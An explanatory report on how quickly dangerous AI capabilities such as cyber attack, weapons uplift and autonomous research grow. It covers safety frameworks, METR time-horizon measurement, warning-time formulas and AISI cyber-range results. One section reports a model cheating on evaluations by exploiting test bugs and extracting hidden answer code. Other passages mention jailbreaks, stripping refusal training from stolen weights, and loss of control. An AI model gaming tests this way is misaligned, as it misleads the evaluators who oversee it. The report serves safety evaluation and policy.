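# How quickly dangerous AI capabilities rise between model generations and during post-training

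## What dangerous capabilities are and why their speed matters

A dangerous capability is a skill of an AI system that could enable severe harm. Developers and governments worry mostly about skill at attacking computer systems, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and working for long stretches without human direction, including on AI research. Such skills are usually a by-product of training for other purposes. For example, training a model to write and repair software also makes it better at finding security flaws in other people's software.

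Most developers plan to test each new model for early signs of dangerous capabilities and strengthen their safeguards when those signs appear, rather than build every safeguard in advance. This lets them put off guarding against dangers that may be many years away, but it works only if the time between the first sign and the danger is long enough to build the missing safeguards. That time depends on how fast dangerous capabilities rise, both from one generation of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models of their day) to the next and during the training of a single model.

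### How a frontier model comes into being

Developers first pre-train a frontier model by repeatedly adjusting a very large neural network to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. All later training is called post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and train it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. They also use reinforcement learning to train its reasoning, giving it problems whose answers a program can check and rewarding reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

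The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, traced many of the biggest gains of the preceding year to post-training and to letting models use more computing power on each answer, rather than to bigger models. Over that year, the 50% time horizon of the best systems (the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long it takes skilled humans) rose from 18 minutes to over 2 hours on one set of software and reasoning tasks. Newer models have long since passed those levels, but the source of the gains still matters because it means a new release can be much more capable without a new base model. The useful unit for measuring speed is therefore the model generation, meaning the step from one frontier release to the next from the same developer, whether or not the base model is new.

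A developer's own employees usually use a finished model first, for work such as programming and research. The developer then releases it to customers and keeps changing it through updates and new tools. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ties its protections to these steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour during internal use, and defences against misuse at scale after release.

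A dangerous capability can first appear at any of these points. Pre-training alone may supply the knowledge. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took this view and applied its stricter safety level to a model that was dangerous at any stage of training, such as before the developer had taught it to refuse requests. But checkpoints, the versions saved partway through training, are hard to test because a half-trained model without fine-tuning may do badly for reasons that have little to do with what it will soon be able to do. Reinforcement learning can then add skill between one checkpoint and the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, well before the model is released.

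A model can cause harm before release, because internal use gives it real tools and real access. After release, a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act) can bring out skills that the original tests missed. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 by counting a capability as present if further fine-tuning, tools or prompting would produce it for less than 1% of the total training cost.

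### What the skills look like

The most recent example is in cyber attack. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with unrestricted use of such a model would depend much less on the rare specialists who do this work by hand.

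The standard worry about weapons is that a model could act as an expert adviser to someone who wants to build one. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field, who gets from a model the interactive advice that a specialist would give. Karnofsky would count the capability as present if such a person had a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. Few people have the expertise today, and even fewer also want to use it this way. If a model supplied the expertise, the only remaining limit would be how few people want to cause such harm. The quantity to measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have.

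Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers a harder case, in which a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars uses a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could develop a new weapon. Models could start helping novices with known weapons and experts with new ones at quite different times, so there may be no single date on which models become dangerous in biology.

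In long autonomous work, a system plans, acts and corrects its errors over hours or days. AI research is the example most relevant to speed. Anthropic will treat its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if two years of AI progress happen in one and the automation of research is a plausible cause. The company concentrates on this skill because AI that speeds up AI research could make the other threats develop very quickly too. The next models might then improve faster than rates measured on past models suggest. Long autonomous work also brings closer what OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls loss of control, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

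### Thresholds and the if-then plan

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 was among the first to use them. The company modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. It placed its models at the time in level 2, where a model might give some information on bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's capability outstripped the company's security measures.

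A year later Karnofsky set out the general form for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If they are not, the developer delays deployment or development until they are. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) His main argument was that people who disagree about when the capability will arrive, or whether it will, can still agree to this, because those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, and those who expect it in fifty years or never have agreed to little more than running tests. A developer that forecasts when its own models will reach the threshold can also work out when each safeguard has to be ready.

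Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods), and also every three months, because fine-tuning and tools improve between large training runs. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute below the level of concern. Suppose a model falls just short of the trigger at one test and has four times the effective compute by the next. It has then passed the trigger, but is still a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) below the level of concern. If the security measures for the next level exist, the company activates them and continues training. If they don't, it stops training and checks whether the test was too cautious. If the test was not too cautious, training resumes only once the measures are in place.

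The sixfold margin is reliable only if capability rises smoothly with compute. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied instead on observation and rough prediction. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly, but said it might need proper quantitative predictions later.

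The plan has since spread, and in places it has loosened. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that built on such policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the scores cover only written policies, which may differ from what companies do. The wording is perhaps more telling, since most of the twelve used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

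Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has force, but the 2023 plan relied on the promise to pause to cover the possibility that safeguards would be late. Anthropic keeps the option to pause, which covers that possibility less securely.

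OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, similarly sets two main levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting these rules by August 2026, with Astra close to the Critical level in cyber.

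### Warning time and safeguard lead time

Whether an if-then plan leaves enough time depends on two durations. Warning time runs from the detection of the first sign to the arrival of the dangerous capability, and is roughly the remaining capability gap divided by the rate of progress. Safeguard lead time runs from the decision to build a safeguard to when it works as intended. The plan succeeds without a pause if warning time is longer than safeguard lead time and the developer acts promptly.

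In a hypothetical case, a test at the start of January detects the first sign of a dangerous skill, the skill itself arrives at the start of June, and the safeguard against it will not work until October. For those last four months, the developer must either hold the model back or run it without adequate protection. Holding it back protects only against that model. A competitor's model or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may reach the same level in the meantime.

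Warning time starts when someone detects a dangerous capability, so a weak or late test shortens it even if the capability rises slowly. Karnofsky accepted that developers will probably never be able to fully rule out a dangerous capability in a given model. He also warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities came within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be mature enough to contain them. Older industries could learn from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which leaves less room to learn that way. They add that capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist.

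### Safeguards inside and outside the developer

Lead time depends on the safeguard and who has to build it. Developers build many safeguards themselves. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, but users can get around it with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Classifiers are separate models that scan what users type and what the main model writes, and can interrupt an answer. The plans Anthropic published in October 2024 include slower monitoring classifiers to analyze suspicious exchanges in more detail, staff to patch new jailbreaks, and account checks to identify partners who can be trusted with looser limits. Running these measures takes extra compute. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

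Nearly all of these safeguards would fail if someone stole the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anthropic judged in 2023 that anyone holding the weights could almost certainly remove the refusal training for under 1% of the original training cost. So developers also have to guard the weights, for instance by requiring several people to approve any access and planting fake weights to expose intruders. Karnofsky notes that such security takes many practices at once and that a weakness in one can undo much of the rest, which makes it hard to rush into place after a test finds a dangerous capability.

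Other safeguards depend on organisations besides the developer. The main safeguard against cyber attacks is patching, in which a software maker repairs a flaw and every organisation that runs the software then has to install the repair. Against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. Karnofsky acknowledges that strict enough limits on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make some weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a model might drop back to a lower safety level if biological or cyber defences improved.

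A developer can warn software makers and DNA suppliers early, but it cannot control how quickly they strengthen their defences, and if it pauses, they are still exposed to other developers' models. Those outside defences provide most of the protection against misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusal training and run it without the developer's classifiers.

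## How to turn test results into a rate and a warning time

Anyone estimating warning time has to express the remaining capability gap and the rate of progress in the same unit. The most widely used unit is the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced it in 2025, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how to measure it.

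### The horizon of a single model

The first step is to time people on a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the script out of four file names takes a person about 3 seconds, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The harder tasks take 8 hours or more. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the longer tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as 2 hours long (the square root of 1 × 4).

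The researchers then run the model in a scaffold about eight times on each task. A program scores each run. Where a task allows partial scores, the researchers set a threshold based on human performance and count any score below it as a failure.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that fall:

**p = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the time the task takes a human. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The other two numbers, h and β, come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

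For a hypothetical model with an h of 1 hour and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the curve predicts 80% success on 12-minute tasks, 50% on 1-hour tasks and 20% on 5-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes. These task lengths are how long people take, not how long the model spends working. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running tracker of results, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

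The same curve shows why a percentage score is a poor measure of speed. Suppose a test consists only of 1-hour tasks and β stays at 0.86. Doubling a model's horizon from 1 to 2 minutes raises its score from 3% to 5%. Doubling it from 30 minutes to 1 hour raises the score from 36% to 50%, and doubling it from 16 to 32 hours raises the score from 92% to 95%. The model improves by the same factor each time, but the score hardly moves near 0% or 100%. Someone who tracks only the percentage will see little change for a long time, then a sudden jump, then an apparent plateau.

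### From horizons to a doubling time

To get a rate, the researchers plot each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth since late 2024 has been faster.

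The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the method to cyber attack in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In its tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in small self-contained systems. AISI uses the 80% success point instead of the 50% point and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Under those conditions, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

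The token limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but it makes them understate what models can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack, and found that performance would probably improve with more. Recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so results under the limit probably also understate the growth between models.

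### The warning-time formula

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the time left is the number of doublings between the present level and the dangerous one, multiplied by the doubling time. The actual warning time is shorter, because the test may not have brought out everything the model can do and because some time passes before anyone has the result.

**W = D × [log₂(H / h) − log₂(U)] − L**

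- W is the warning time.
- D is the doubling time of the horizon.
- H is the dangerous horizon, the level at which a model would have the dangerous capability.
- h is the measured horizon, at the same success rate as H.
- U is the under-elicitation factor, meaning how many times longer the horizon would be with the best scaffold, prompts and token budget that someone could realistically use.
- L is the detection delay, from the moment a model first has the measured skill until the people who must act have the result.

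The expression log₂(H / h) is the number of doublings from h to H. Suppose a test finds a horizon of 1 hour, the dangerous horizon is 16 hours and the doubling time is 4 months. From 1 to 16 hours is four doublings. If better elicitation would have doubled the measured horizon, the model has already covered one of them. The remaining three take 12 months, and if the result arrived 4 months late, the warning time is 8 months. That is enough for a safeguard that takes six months to build and too little for one that takes nine. Changing one input at a time gives quite different answers:

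| Change to the example | Warning time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Doubling time of 8 months instead of 4 | 20 months |
| Detection delay of 1 month instead of 4 | 11 months |
| Under-elicitation factor of 8 instead of 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous horizon of 4 hours instead of 16 | 0 |

The result can also be negative, which means that the dangerous capability arrived before anyone detected the first sign.

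The detection delay is the easiest input to shorten. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's horizon, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. It also skips some models. Its tracker listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a horizon after a May 2026 update. If a company uses a model internally before release, the delay should start when the internal version first had the skill, which may be well before an outside tester gets access.

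The under-elicitation factor belongs in the formula only if the dangerous horizon is defined by what a well-equipped user could get out of a model. If the developer set the danger level using the same weak scaffold and token limit as the test, the two understatements cancel, and subtracting the factor would count under-elicitation twice.

The example also assumes a steady doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the remaining three would take 10.8 months instead of 12, and the warning would shrink to just under 7 months.

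### Errors in the measured horizon

If a horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the warning time is off by one doubling time. The errors below are in months and assume a doubling time of 4 months, as in the example.

Long tasks are expensive to time, so test suites contain few of them. AISI had only six that were eight hours or longer. Even with the token limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. When a model fails almost nothing, which is called saturation, there is no data to show where success begins to fall, so the logistic curve can't give the estimate an upper bound. Without the token limit, AISI could not calculate horizons at all.

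*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 15 months of warning. Lee writes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. By then METR (2026) had described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated, and it now calls readings above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new chart includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

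A rate should be calculated from time horizons measured on one version of the task suite, because changing the tasks can change the estimate for the same model. When METR re-estimated 14 models on its expanded suite in January 2026, each model's horizon moved somewhat, though generally within the earlier confidence interval.

Estimating task lengths introduces errors. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks instead of timing people on them, and AISI relied on expert estimates for nearly two-thirds of its suite. The timed tasks are also biased, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. More than half of the people failed on many of the longest tasks, so the recorded times are probably too short, which makes the models' horizons too short as well.

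*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%, which would remove about 1.5 to 2 months of warning if the dangerous horizon stayed the same. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly 5 months. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis is a pseudonymous blog post with mostly AI-written code, but the code is public and the results fit what others found. Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all models' horizons together. AISI's doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

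The results also depend on which people were timed on the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample. If that bias is the same at every task length, it shifts all horizons by a similar factor and does not change the rate. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

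The definition of "human time" can matter more than any of this. On five real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons correspond to the times of the contractors, who were new to the project. Suppose a security expert says that an attack takes an experienced team 16 hours, and an analyst enters 16 hours as the dangerous horizon. The same attack might take contractors 80 hours or more, and with that figure the formula would give at least 9 months more warning. Five issues are too few for a reliable conversion between the two groups' times, but the times clearly differ.

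Human time is also only a proxy for difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, finds it useful for comparing very different tasks, but notes that models do quickly some things that would take a person extremely long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose nearly steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range will be too short for the range from 1 to 16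 hours.

### Choosing 50% or 80%

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the difference can be larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An analyst who compared the 27 minutes with a dangerous horizon set at 50% success would overstate the warning time by more than a year. In the 2025 paper, the doubling times were almost the same at both success rates (207 and 204 days), so the choice of success rate mainly affects the measured gap between the model's horizon and the dangerous one.

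Which success rate to use depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only occasional success, whereas a model that replaces a researcher has to be dependable. Retrying helps less than the average success rate suggests, because a model can fail some tasks every time. On tasks close to GPT-5's own horizon, where its average success rate is about half, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

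### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

METR's (2026) June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, showed how much scoring rules can matter. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

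METR's standard practice is to score such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of warning.

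METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Cheating rates may also depend on the prompts and the wording of the instructions, so part of the disagreement between the three values may come from the test itself.

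Scoring every cheating run as a failure is reasonable when testing whether a model can do long software projects. It is less reasonable when testing for cyberattack ability, because exploiting a flaw in the test's software to get around its rules is close to the dangerous skill. Testers interested in cyber risk should at least count those runs separately.

### Why the dangerous horizon is a judgement

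Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how much harm a model could do, because the test tasks differ from real attacks. A program can score the tasks, no other agents interfere, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. A real intruder in a company's network faces defenders who respond, and one careless step may expose the whole operation. AISI says its trend does not show when models will reach any particular threshold or how they would perform against defended systems.

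Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Witkin goes further, saying that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether severe risks will arrive. That seems too strong as a claim about the rate of progress, but there is a good deal of support for caution about using the benchmark to judge how capable models are at a given time. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight.

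In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart dramatically overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Some of the gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the project, a 3-hour task might take a newcomer 15 hours or more, judging by METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers. Naam's evidence of slower growth covers only June to October at one company, which is little data for estimating a rate.

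All this suggests setting the dangerous horizon higher than the harmful task's nominal length, but there is also a reason to set it lower. METR does not count a thousand separate 1-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. But a thousand separate 1-hour break-ins could do enormous damage, and a model with a horizon of about an hour could attempt them all.

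Analysts have so far relied on argument to decide which time horizon counts as dangerous. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks that take one month of work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, and said they could not rule out catastrophic harm from a model at that level. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon at 162 minutes (range 75 to 350) and judged that the model added little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself beyond human control. METR also considered that the model's design and training incentives had not changed in ways that mattered for those risks.

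In the invented example, a dangerous horizon of 167 hours gives more than 21 months of warning, while one of 4 hours gives none. A developer should therefore choose the dangerous horizon before seeing a new model's results, record the success rate and whose working time it refers to, and calculate the warning time for a low and a high value of the horizon.

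## How fast cyber skills have risen

AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models since its founding in November 2023, and its cyber results are one of the few public series long enough to measure how fast skills have risen. They cover the share of short tasks that models complete, the time horizon on those tasks, and progress through simulated attacks on whole networks. Skills on the short tasks rose steadily at first, then faster. Models went from never finishing the simulated attacks to finishing them every time within months, though some calculation is needed to tell how much of that change was a real jump in skill.

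### From apprentice tasks to expert tasks

AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels, according to the skill and experience a person would need. Models completed apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience.

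The logistic curve from the previous section can turn those percentages into a rough doubling time for the horizon. The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose from −2.3 at 9% to 0 at 50%. If the apprentice tasks all take a person about the same time and the slope β is again 0.86, dividing that rise by β gives 2.7, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 15. That is nearly four doublings in two years, or one about every six months. The slope is borrowed and the tasks surely vary in length, so the real figure could easily be four months or eight.

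Expert-level cyber tasks had come within reach of AI models by the spring of 2026. According to gentic.news, AISI measured success rates of 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5 on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises (self-contained puzzles solved by breaking into a system and finding a hidden string). These scores are far enough from 0% and 100% to reflect progress well. The 19-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is large, but GPT-5.4 already succeeded about half the time, and GPT-5.5 still failed more than a quarter of the time.

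### A shrinking doubling time

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon doubled every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. If the horizon becomes dangerous at 16 times its measured length, it would reach that point after four doublings, which take 32 months at the earlier rate and 19 at the later one. The revision would then leave 13 fewer months to prepare safeguards than the November estimate implied.

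The faster estimate is based on a small number of models, though it does not depend on any single one. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024, again at 80% success. METR uses different tasks and completion times from different people, so its results give the estimate some independent support, although the two series share many models and software work is closely related to hacking.

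Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI wrote in its post on the two models that it could not tell whether this was an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The suite was too close to saturation to settle the question because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours.

Saturation of this kind mainly makes it uncertain how far above the trend a model is, and doesn't explain why the model is above it at all. A better reason for doubt is that both estimates rely on the suite's six longest tasks, for which AISI has timed only a few people. If those tasks happen to suit AI models, or if a faster expert would finish them in half the time, the two models would be closer to the old trend than they appear.

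It has become harder to see Anthropic's Mythos as an isolated break, because OpenAI's model did about as well within weeks. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, had already argued that Mythos was no "isolated breakthrough". It cited OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and progress reported by the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group, and predicted that a whole class of such models would spread.

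### The Last Ones

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills in the right order over a long attack, while a short task tests one or a few skills at a time. AISI's first widely reported range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company network with no active defenders. The attack has 32 steps and starts from a foothold inside the network. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's tests of seven models released before March 2026, estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 14 hours.

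The best of the seven was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which completed an average of 15.6 of the 32 steps at a cost of about £65 per attempt. The summary describes this as a sixfold improvement over 18 months. This progress came before any model finished the range, so a count of finished attacks would not have shown it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that a newer checkpoint of it succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete AISI's second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's later count, and 2 of 10 by an earlier one.

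Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the range, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%, so the difference between 2 and 3 successes is not meaningful.

### Why a range is close to all-or-nothing

A model completes an attack only if it gets through every step on which the goal depends. If there are n such steps, and the model succeeds at each with probability q regardless of how the others went, its chance of completing the range is

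**P = qⁿ**

The chance of completing all 32 steps, P, is about 3% if the model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and about 72% if it succeeds 99% of the time. The middle column below shows how far a model gets on average if its attempt ends at the first failure.

| Success rate on each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
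| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

When a model's success rate per step rises from 80% to 90%, its failure rate per step halves, but the share of attempts it completes barely increases. When the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, that share rises from about one in five to nearly three in four. Someone who ran ten attempts with each new model and recorded only completions would probably see none for several generations, then a mixed result, then success nearly every time. AISI also charts the average number of steps completed, which starts rising much earlier and so gives more warning.

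Claude Opus 4.6's average of 15.6 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per step, and Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts correspond to about 96%. By this simple calculation, Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, has a failure rate of just under 4% per step, compared with roughly 5% for Opus 4.6, which gets halfway on average.

Real attacks are less regular than the formula assumes. It predicts that Opus 4.6 would complete the range about once in every five attempts, but cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, which relays AISI's findings, reports that no publicly released model had completed it before April. Some steps are probably much harder than others. A model that cannot do one step will never complete the range, however good it is at the other 31, and learning that step can take it from never finishing to finishing often.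 However, a model that notices a failure and finds another way gets further than the formula predicts.

By the same formula, if all steps take about the same time, halving the failure rate per step doubles the length of attack that a model can complete at a given success rate, which is one doubling of the horizon. Moving from one end of the table to the other, from 90% to 99% success per step, means cutting the failure rate tenfold. That is 3.3 doublings, which would take nearly 16 months at AISI's February rate. A steady trend can therefore produce a steep rise in completions, spread over several model releases.

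### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. The model had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network without hints. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to that target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

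AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 completed runs (an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

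| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models can no longer be told apart by success rate, but they still differ in time and cost. In the little more than two months between their releases, the median run became nearly three times faster and the median cost fell by about 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. For an attacker with many targets, this second improvement could matter as much as the first, since the same money would pay for more than twice as many attempts.

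The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. AISI considers the results a minimum, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

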